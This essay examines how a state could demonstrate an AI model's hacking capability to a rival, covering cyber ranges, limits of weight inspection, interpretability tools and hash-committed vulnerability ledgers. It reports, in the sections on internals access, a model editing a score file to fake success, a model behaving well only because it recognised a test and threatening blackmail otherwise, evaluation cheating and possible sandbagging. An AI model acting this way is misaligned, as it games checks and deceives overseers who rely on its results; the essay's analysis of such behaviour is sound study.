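# Showing a rival what an AI model can do in cyberspace without handing over the model

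## What would a state have to show its rival?

AI models can now break into simulated computer networks without human help, and governments treat that ability as a matter of national security. A state that has such a model may want to convince a rival of something true about it, either that the model is strong enough to make attacking its owner unwise or that it is too weak to justify an arms race. Researchers on AI governance treat this as a problem of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It calls the state that tries to demonstrate something the prover and the state that weighs the evidence the verifier. The same roles exist when there is no agreement and one state wants another to believe its claim.

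Handing over the model would be the most direct proof, but it would also give the rival the model's capability. The state therefore has to find another way to show what the model can do.

### Models, weights and a 32-step test

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies the files has a copy of the model. Inference means running the model on an input to compute its output. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word. The number of tokens a tester allows is a rough measure of how much computing the model may use on a task. A model by itself only produces text, so to attack anything it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

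An evaluation is a test of what a model can do under stated conditions. The most realistic hacking evaluations take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers try out attacks and score them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests the most advanced models, often before their release, has built several. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an AISI range named The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human professionals about 20 hours. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must map it, steal passwords and move from machine to machine to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones for scoring.

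Suppose that State A has a secret model, and that State B wants to know whether the model can complete this attack.

Test results from public models give an idea of what an answer looks like. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish the range, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. By the summer, four models had finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the same assessment, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished in 1 of 10 attempts.

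The test is no longer hard. AISI reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had solved a tougher range in every run they completed. The older range is still a good example because its design and many models' scores on it are public. Even a clear "yes" would give B only limited information. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended network, because the range has no human defenders and attackers are not penalized for setting off alarms.

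### Why the weights cannot serve as the proof

An inspector who receives a model's weights has the model itself and can copy it onto as many machines as are available to hold it. Missile inspections are different because inspectors can count missiles without acquiring any.

The nearest public parallel is the open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the files. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can then no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot reverse any of this. Use is also cheap. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of one 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range at about $46 for one leading open model and $1.19 for another. If A gave B its weights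 to settle an argument about the 32-step attack, B could be running its own attacks the same week for little more than the cost of chips and electricity.

A can safely give B a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse or to match with another file. Publishing the hash commits A to a particular file, and anyone who later examines a file can check whether it is the same one. The hash doesn't show what the model can do, so it is useful only alongside other evidence.

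### Four claims

A might want B to believe any of four things about its model, and they need different evidence.

A lower bound is a claim that a capability is at least a certain level. In the example, A asserts that its model can complete the 32-step range. One genuine success proves this even if other attempts fail, since a model that succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 can still complete the range. B's best challenge is to show that a human operator helped or that the model found a way to score without doing the work. The second is a real concern, because AISI disclosed in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A success can also be honest but easier than the tester intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that on the tougher range, Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without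 first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. Such discoveries invalidate A's proof, but to refute the claim itself, B would have to show that the model cannot complete the range at all. A gains if B believes a lower bound, because B will then hesitate to attack and may concede more in negotiations. If the claim is true, B also gains by avoiding a fight based on bad information.

An upper bound is a claim that a capability does not exceed some limit, such as that A's model cannot complete the range. One success refutes the claim, but no number of failures can fully prove it, partly because of chance. A model that finishes one attempt in ten still has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9 to the tenth power). The larger reason is that testers may fail at elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous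 AI cyber capability advancing?* that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold in its shorter tests, and that both choices understate what the models can do. It also called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An upper bound serves a state that wants to calm its rival. B also benefits if the claim is true, because it can stop preparing for a threat that does not exist, but a false claim leaves A with the advantage of surprise.

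The identity claim is that the model tested is the model in use. Believing this claim is of little use to either state by itself, but a test result is of little use without it. AISI's results show why a shared name isn't enough to establish it. After its April report, the institute received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the weights) of Mythos Preview, under the same name. AISI found that it completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve. A hash that doesn't match would refute an identity claim at once, but a matching hash provides less support than it seems to, because the same weights can do more with a better scaffold or with their safeguards switched off. The claim therefore has to cover the whole system. B also has to know which way A would be tempted to cheat, since A might substitute a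 stronger model to impress B or a weaker one to reassure it.

The last claim, completeness, is that A has no stronger model that it hasn't declared. A single hidden model would make this false, and B can never finish looking for one. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims like this one among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. If true, this claim would help B the most, because B fears the state and everything it might run. A gains from being believed only if it is trying to reassure B.

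Which of the four claims A needs therefore depends on its purpose. If A wants to deter B, it needs a lower bound and enough of an identity claim to show that the model that succeeded is A's to use. Having a stronger model in reserve doesn't weaken this case. If A wants to reassure B, it needs an upper bound, an identity claim and a completeness claim, and if any one of them fails, the other two can't reassure B.

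### Why B cannot take A's word for it

The standard account of why rivals fail to inform each other comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It begins with a puzzle: war destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, all measured as shares of what is in dispute. If neither side likes to gamble, A will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will let A have any share below *p* + *b*. Because both costs are positive, *p* − *a* is less than *p* + *b*, and both sides prefer any division that gives A a share between the two to war. In Fearon's illustration, two states dispute $100, war costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so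 both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The gap can vanish when the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects war to be worth $80, and $100 cannot be split to give both sides that much. More generally, if A puts its chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, the gap starts to shrink when *p* and *r* add up to more than 1, and no deal is left once the excess is larger than the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize. A secret model that can break into networks can produce such a disagreement, because A counts it in its own estimate and B does not know that it exists.

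A can't simply tell B how strong it is because, as Fearon argues, each side has private information and reasons to misstate it. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide it to avoid exposing a weakness or to keep open the chance of a successful first strike. If B became more cautious whenever A announced a powerful model, A would do best to announce one whether or not it had one. B can work this out, so it learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves this result for any statement that costs its speaker nothing. He argues that a signal is informative only if it is costly in a way that might discourage a weaker or less determined state from sending it. His examples include building weapons and mobilising troops.

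A witnessed test would serve the same purpose in a different way, because a state with a weak model could not pass it no matter how much it spent.

Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example of miscalculated strength. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. His government had better intelligence on Russian forces and a better idea of how far its own army had improved. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 1, and the Tsar's government refused the compromises Japan kept offering.

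Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given dispute ends in fighting depends partly on chance. Fearon also names a second cause of war, the inability of states to bind themselves to a bargain they would later want to break. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this second problem is the more dangerous one in a race for superhuman AI. A convincing demonstration of A's model would not solve it, but would still be worth pursuing because it would remove one source of miscalculation.

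### Why showing an exploit spends it

Most weapons keep their value after a display, so a state can parade a missile and still fire it later. Hacking, however, depends on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, and exploits, which are working methods of using those flaws. If state A proves its strength by showing its rival B an exploit against B's own systems, B learns where the flaw is and can patch it. The exploit then stops working on every machine B has patched, so A can lose the capability it demonstrated. Fearon noticed a similar problem with war plans, which states rarely publish because an enemy who knows them fights better.

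A state with a capable model loses less by disclosing a flaw, because the model can look for another. The strongest models are already productive at the later stage of the work, turning known flaws into exploits. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, UK AISI / CAISI found that the most capable models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Giving away an exploit is a small sacrifice for a state whose model steadily finds flaws and builds exploits, but a large one for a state that has a single good exploit and is bluffing about the rest. Disclosure therefore partly meets Fearon's requirement for a signal, that a bluffing state would be less willing to send it.

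Demonstrating a model on a simulated network gives away much less than demonstrating it on real systems. The designers of the 32-step range planted its route, so a model can follow it without revealing any flaw in B's real systems. That advantage may shrink as the tests get harder. Zero Energy has no planted route, and Help Net Security reports that the models did their own security research and devised new techniques to get through it. A full record of such a run could teach a rival something useful.

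### The kinds of evidence on offer

B can learn some things without A's help. Harack and colleagues judge that satellite images and intelligence work can show in broad terms what a rival has invested in chips and power, but are of limited use for learning what the chips compute. B needs A's cooperation to learn that, and both sides will have secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that the verifier's tests may also be sensitive, and that a prover who knows them in advance can train its model to pass.

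The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sorts cooperative methods into audits by people, records that are hard to falsify, hardware that produces evidence of what it has done, and protection for whistleblowers. To support a claim about hacking, A has six main options. It can publish vulnerabilities that its model has found, enter the model in an open competition, or let a third party test the model. It can run B's test inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor built to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It can offer a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Or it can let B check how A uses its data centres' computing time. Only this last method covers more than the model A has chosen to show.

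## Why can a model's hacking ability not be read from its weights?

None of these methods judges the model's ability by inspecting its weights. If that worked, A could let an inspector whom both states trust examine the weights file, or publish a few measurements of it, and nobody would have to stage an attack. But if B had the file and studied it without running the model, it would learn a good deal about the model's size and cost and almost nothing about whether the model can break into a network.

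### What the file shows at once

GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can stand in for A's secret one. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5* (2026), gives its size as 744 billion weights, also called parameters. B could work this out without the card, because a weights file is a set of large tables of numbers, and common formats begin with an index that lists every table's name, dimensions and numerical precision. B could calculate the parameter count from the dimensions and infer most of the architecture from the names and dimensions together. A short settings file usually supplies the rest. Glenn Lockwood's page on the model, also titled *GLM-5*, lists the kind of detail B would find, such as 78 main layers and a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens. Most of the layers contain 256 "experts", which are blocks of weights. The model uses only nine of them for each token, so about 40 billion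 of the 744 billion weights take part in producing it.

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model's 744 billion weights take up 1,488 billion bytes, or about 1.5 terabytes. At eight bits, they take up half as much. Chips have to hold the weights in memory to run the model. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so B would need at least 11 H200s for the 16-bit version or 6 for the eight-bit one, plus some memory for the text the model is working on.

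B can also estimate the computation needed per token. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight in use. That makes about 80 billion operations per token, and 8 × 10¹⁸ for an attempt of 100 million tokens on the 32-step range. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need a little over two hours at full speed, which real systems don't reach.

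These figures would help B estimate what an attack costs A, but they are a poor guide to whether it would succeed. Z.ai's card reports that GLM-5 solved 43.2 per cent of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark built around known software flaws, while DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model of broadly similar size, solved 17.3 per cent. Checkpoints of one model normally share the same architecture and size, so B would probably have read the same figures off both checkpoints of Mythos Preview, yet one finished the 32-step range twice as often as the other. Much of the difference between such models comes from their training, and a weights file contains no record of that. Z.ai reports that it trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, but someone with only the file could not verify this.

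### No part of the file is the hacking part

A model's weights determine how it will respond to any input, including a hacking task, but the only general way to find out is to run the calculation. Knowledge of passwords or network protocols has no labelled place in the weights. Each output depends on billions of weights acting together, and the model also uses most of them for ordinary programming or prose.

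A weight's position in a model has no fixed meaning. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research that treats trained weights as data, notes that many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a layer changes nothing if the matching swap is made in the next layer. Each expert block in GLM-5 has 2,048 internal units, and the number of ways to order them without changing any output is almost 5,900 digits long. An inspector therefore can't learn where hacking skill sits in one model and look in the same place in the next.

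An attack also depends on the target's responses, which are not in the weights file. On the 32-step range, the model issues a command, reads what the simulated network sends back and uses that to choose its next command. To work out what the model would do at step 20, B has to supply the network's responses to all the earlier commands, which means running the test.

### One set of weights, many scores

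Even a complete understanding of the weights would not give B a single figure for hacking ability, because the same weights perform differently in different scaffolds. Z.ai's card gives an example with two older models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. In the Terminus 2 scaffold, GLM-4.7 scored 41.0 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, GLM-4.7 fell to 32.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose to 46.4, reversing their ranking. Z.ai also removed a two-hour time limit and allowed longer replies in the second set-up, so the scaffolds weren't the only difference, but A would be free to change all of these things too.

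The token budget matters at least as much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and Irregular, a company that runs its own hacking evaluations, raised the limits on some of their private tests, AISI to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular to 1,000 turns. AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work, so that they could keep track of a long attempt, and Irregular did something similar. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

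AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. To show what this could mean for a safety decision, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That 25-point gain over 4.6 doublings is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. A state could easily afford this, as AISI's attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

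The logarithmic rule is tentative because AISI made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely and could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. AISI also notes that the rule may not hold for all software work, citing results from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

The pattern appears on the 32-step range. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes an AISI chart of steps completed against tokens used, in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early while the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. At 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of six more steps than its nearest competitor, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit and expected it to improve further with more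 tokens.

In AISI's shorter tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the usual token cap, but not on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt, with no change to its weights. To judge how dangerous A's model is, B needs to know what software A will put around it and how much A will spend on each attempt, and B can't learn either from the file.

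### What a mathematical proof can cover

Engineers can sometimes prove how a network will behave without trying every input. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presents a program that does this for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit can be in one of two states. Once the program has fixed the state of every unit, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve easily. But a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is more than 10³⁰ for *n* = 100.

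Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It lets the inputs and outputs of some units disagree for a while, repairs the disagreements as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It was able to check a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. But the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Later work remains on the scale of *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the approach to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

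The main obstacle is the lack of an exact statement to prove, and faster computers would not remove it. A rule for a collision-avoidance system can be exact because it links a few measurements, such as the distance and heading of another aircraft, to a choice among a few manoeuvres. Nobody has written a comparable formula for "can break into a company network". It would have to describe every relevant network, every reply those networks might send, and every sequence of commands that counts as success.

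### Predicting performance from weights

The best evidence that weights can reveal performance comes from much smaller networks. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 of them to classify images. All had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights each, but their training data and settings varied. The researchers then reduced each network to 56 numbers, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, and trained a program to predict from these how accurately the network would classify new images. They trained the program on half of the networks and tested it on the rest.

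The program's predictions were very accurate, even though it had never seen the test networks run. Its R² was between 0.984 and 0.993 on the four sets of images, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average every time.

The program performed worse on less familiar networks. Unterthiner and colleagues used a version of it to rank larger image networks of a different design by accuracy. The rank correlations with true accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.59, which means it put about 64 to 80 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. B could hardly base its defence on that. Unterthiner and colleagues left open whether the method would work on language models, but they cited work by Charles Martin, Michael Mahoney and others which found that more elaborate weight statistics tracked the quality of leading vision and language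 models of the time.

Later research has broadened the field without closing this gap. Han and colleagues list studies that predict the accuracy of undocumented models from a public repository, but they also report that researchers have tested most methods only on small or medium-sized networks, and that working directly on the full weights of large models takes a prohibitive amount of computing. What these methods try to predict also remains modest. *The Reference Matters* (2026) gives the category of data a model comes from as an example. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) predicts properties of networks from their responses to chosen inputs. That may be more promising, but it involves running the network, so it is a kind of test.

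A predictor of hacking ability would have too few models to learn from, and more computing power would not fix that. Unterthiner and colleagues had tens of thousands of networks whose accuracy they had measured. AISI's April chart for the 32-step range had only nine models, and their developers keep the weights secret. The model B cares about may also be stronger than all nine, and therefore unlike any the predictor was trained on. Image accuracy is also easier to predict, because each small network had learned only to classify images, while a language model learns to hack alongside thousands of other things.

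### Reading a model while it runs

Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what a model is computing as it handles an input. Their methods have improved a great deal. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, introduced a tool that translates some of these activations into words.

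The Jacobian lens is named after the mathematical term for a table of sensitivities. It has one table for each layer, showing how a small change in that layer's activations would alter the model's final layer, at the current token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by its table, and then by the table the model uses to turn its last layer into words, gives a ranked list of the words those activations make the model more likely to output at some point.

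The list often contains words the model never writes. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which is good evidence that the pattern helped produce the answer. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, gives an example closer to hacking. When the model read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the lens showed "ERROR".

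The lens's main limitation for B is that it works on the activations a particular input produces, so B would have to give the model a network to attack before the lens could show anything about how the model attacks one. Even if the lens showed that the model had detected a bug, B still wouldn't know whether the model could exploit it and complete the other 31 steps. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It covers mainly single-token concepts, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. According to Anthropic, the patterns it identifies account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, although multi-step reasoning nearly disappears without them.

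Other interpretability methods also depend on inputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) surveys several that find recurring patterns in a model's activations, or alter some activations and observe the effect on the output. These methods can help explain how a model solved a problem, but none of them measures how hard a problem the model could solve.

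### When the owner wants to mislead

The difficulties so far would exist even if A were completely honest. If A wants to deceive B, it can also choose which weights to show and prepare them for the inspection. Work on small networks suggests this might be easy. Unterthiner and colleagues report that multiplying all the weights of one of their networks by the same positive number leaves its accuracy unchanged. Yet when they shrank the weights to a tenth or less, predictions of accuracy from the raw weights moved by more than 11 percentage points on average. They weren't trying to fool the predictor, but an owner who was could search for changes that make a model look weaker or stronger without affecting its ability.

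Interpretability tools may have a similar weakness. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model in a way that changed which words the lens picked up, and they used this to improve its behaviour. A state might use similar training to make a model look harmless, though the researchers did not test that.

B also cannot assume that a careful enough search of the file would find everything A put there. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of querying will reveal, and that for certain simple kinds of model, no feasible examination of the weights will reveal it either.

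### What access to internals adds to a test

If B has to rely on running the model, it still matters how much the testers can see while it runs. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internals, such as activations. With white-box access, they have everything, including the weights. De facto white-box access falls between the last two. It lets testers run any analysis they like on the model but not copy it.

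*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only a model's outputs will miss too much. Testers with deeper access can calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards or trigger planted behaviour. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further). In a hacking test, this could stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so that testers can see what it does when it attempts them.

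Some of the best examples for this argument have since come from the Jacobian lens. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file that held the score. While the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". A tool that flags such cheating would make a claimed success on the 32-step range more convincing.

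In another Anthropic experiment, researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with being tested, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour had depended at least partly on recognising the test. A model might likewise fail a hacking test because it recognises the test and holds back, or because its owner trained it to hold back. This problem comes up again with upper bounds.

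Access to internals supplements a black-box test but cannot replace it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit because black-box results come from the system's actual behaviour. A completed attack demonstrates the ability B wanted to know about, whereas a word in the lens is only a clue to what the model is doing. If A only wants to prove a lower bound on that ability, a well-supervised success may therefore be enough, with the lens as a check against cheating. Internals are more useful to B when A claims that its model is weak, because B then has to decide whether a failure was genuine.

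A has good reason to resist giving B's testers deeper access, since each extra level exposes more of what A is trying to protect. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the best format but currently unfeasible, and they warn that remote evaluation exposes a model to theft by states. They are considering a company that fears theft by outsiders, whereas A would be giving access to the state it fears. Running B's tools inside a secure enclave that releases only their conclusions might ease this conflict if both states trust the hardware.

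## What do disclosed vulnerabilities prove?

Disclosing vulnerabilities gives B no access to the model. A points its model at widely used software, reports the flaws it finds to the software's maintainers, and lets B confirm that they are real. If A publishes a flaw before the maintainers have fixed it, anyone can exploit it, but until A publishes, B has only A's word that A knows of any flaws. A can avoid this problem by first publishing a hash of its report, called a commitment, just as it could publish a hash of its weights.

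### How a hash commitment works

Suppose A's model finds a flaw in a mail server. A writes a report that names the program, file and line, and explains that a message header longer than 256 bytes overwrites memory. A adds a random 128-bit number to the end, hashes the whole document and publishes the hash, which looks like a meaningless string of characters. Months later, once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, A publishes the report and the random number. B runs the same hash function on them, and if the result matches, A must have had that report when it published the hash.

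The commitment is binding, meaning that A can't swap in a different report later. To do that, A would need to find two documents with the same hash. With a sound hash function that outputs *n* bits, this takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 attempts. For SHA3-512, that is 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far beyond any computer.

The hash hides the report because B can't work backwards from one to the other. But B could still guess. If A had hashed only the name of one of 680 software projects, B could hash all 680 names and see which one matched. Hashing a random number along with the report prevents this, because B would have to guess the number too, and it has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

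A commitment guarantees nothing about the document's contents. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published 15 hashes of reports and exploits when Anthropic announced the model in April. They acknowledged in a footnote that the files behind the hashes "could be empty".

### Anthropic's ledger

The largest public example is a ledger of flaws that Anthropic's Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Claude proposes candidates, and six outside security firms try to reproduce some of them, discard the false ones and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings straight to the maintainers without this check. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

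| Stage | Findings | Who has checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude only |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) | Outside firms |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 | Outside firms for 1,862; no outside check for 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers have replied, not necessarily agreed |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers have changed the code |

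The 94.2 per cent figure covers only findings that the firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches more reliable, although it lags because patches take a long time.

The ledger has 7,349 entries, each a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into the hash, including the project, the flaw's location, a technical description, steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the program that demonstrates it. The list does not mention a random number to prevent guessing, but a rival would have to guess pages of free text word for word, which protects the secret nearly as well. Each entry first shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after telling the maintainers. When the disclosure period ends, it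 names the project and publishes the hashed document for anyone to check.

The ledger's "date committed" is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic warns that it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. In May, Anthropic had presented the ledger as a way to prove that date. Outsiders can rely only on the date of publication, preferably as recorded by someone else. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals on a public mailing list the day after the launch, when they stood at 1,596 flaws in 281 projects. Anthropic also publishes a single hash of all the data in each dated version of the ledger, so anyone who saves that hash can detect later changes.

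Without a reliable date, A could pass off other people's discoveries as its own. A patch reveals where the flaw was, so A could study the patch, then write and backdate a report. The security company VulnCheck found 18 revealed entries whose flaws the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This has an innocent explanation, since Anthropic has a long queue and other researchers are searching the same code. But B should credit A with such a finding only if B saw the hash before the patch came out.

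### Can B trust the hashes A hasn't opened?

B can't check anything about a hash until A opens it. Critics raised this problem as soon as Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains that the 244-page document describing the model's tests contained neither a count nor a list of these flaws. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that the ledger had shown the same 27 fixed flaws since its launch nearly three weeks earlier, and that ten others had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed. The ledger even omitted the one numbered flaw from the original announcement, which was in the FreeBSD operating system.

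The usual reply is that commitments are meant to be checked later, and each one A opens correctly makes the rest more credible. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw and dozens of others. But this reply depends on A being required to open its commitments, and Anthropic's promise doesn't always require that. In April it promised to reveal the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software, so a flaw it has not reported has no deadline. Garrity also found the general rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* hard to reconcile. In one place Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever is sooner, but in another it would generally wait 45 days after the patch, with further exceptions.

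A might also publish hashes of hundreds of speculative reports and reveal only those that turned out to be right. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash, so B can count the entries that Anthropic has withdrawn. But B can't tell why they were withdrawn, because an entry withdrawn before its details came out shows only the hash and date. Some withdrawals are innocent. In November, three of Anthropic's totals fell because it found that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings.

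B would learn more if it could choose which hashes A opened. If 5 per cent of the entries were worthless, a random sample of 60 would include at least one worthless entry about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For this check, A would have to give up 60 flaws or show them to a third party that both states trusted. The timing of Anthropic's reveals depends on Anthropic and the maintainers, so they are not a random sample.

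### What a real flaw says about the model

Once A has opened a commitment, B can test the flaw without trusting A. The FreeBSD flaw lets anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that takes six network requests. The first five write data into the machine's memory, and the sixth uses that data to give the attacker a permanent login. B could install an old copy of FreeBSD and try the attack. Memory-corruption flaws like this one are easy to confirm because standard tools detect the corruption when it happens. Logic flaws, such as a login page that someone can bypass, are harder to confirm automatically.

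B's test would show that the flaw is real, but not that a model found it. The fields Anthropic lists for its hashes do not include the model's name, its instructions or a log of its work. Carlini and colleagues describe the method separately. They put Mythos Preview in a container cut off from the internet, gave it a program and its source code, and asked it to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, and another copy then filtered the results. They report that the model found almost all the flaws, and wrote the FreeBSD exploit, without human help after the first prompt. For some web browsers, however, the model built the starting point of an attack by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. B has to rely on their account of who did what. Publishing transcripts would help only a little, because a dishonest state could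 give the model hints and delete them afterwards.

The ledger also leaves out what each flaw cost to find. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50. But Carlini and colleagues could not have known in advance which run would find it, and their thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total. Those runs also found several dozen other flaws. If B saw only the run that found the 27-year-old flaw, it would underestimate the cost of that discovery by a factor of up to 400.

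A list of disclosed vulnerabilities also leaves out the model's failures, which can matter more than its successes. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them from outside. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that chained two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. B could not learn from a list of Linux flaws that the model could take over a machine it already had access to but had failed to break into one from outside.

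Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tests exploitation on its own. The severity ratings in the ledger are a poor substitute for such a test. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88 per cent of the 1,868 findings that both assessed, but the firms gave lower ratings to 132 of the 302 that Claude rated critical. Anthropic attributes these lower ratings to the firms' greater knowledge of how each project judges severity.

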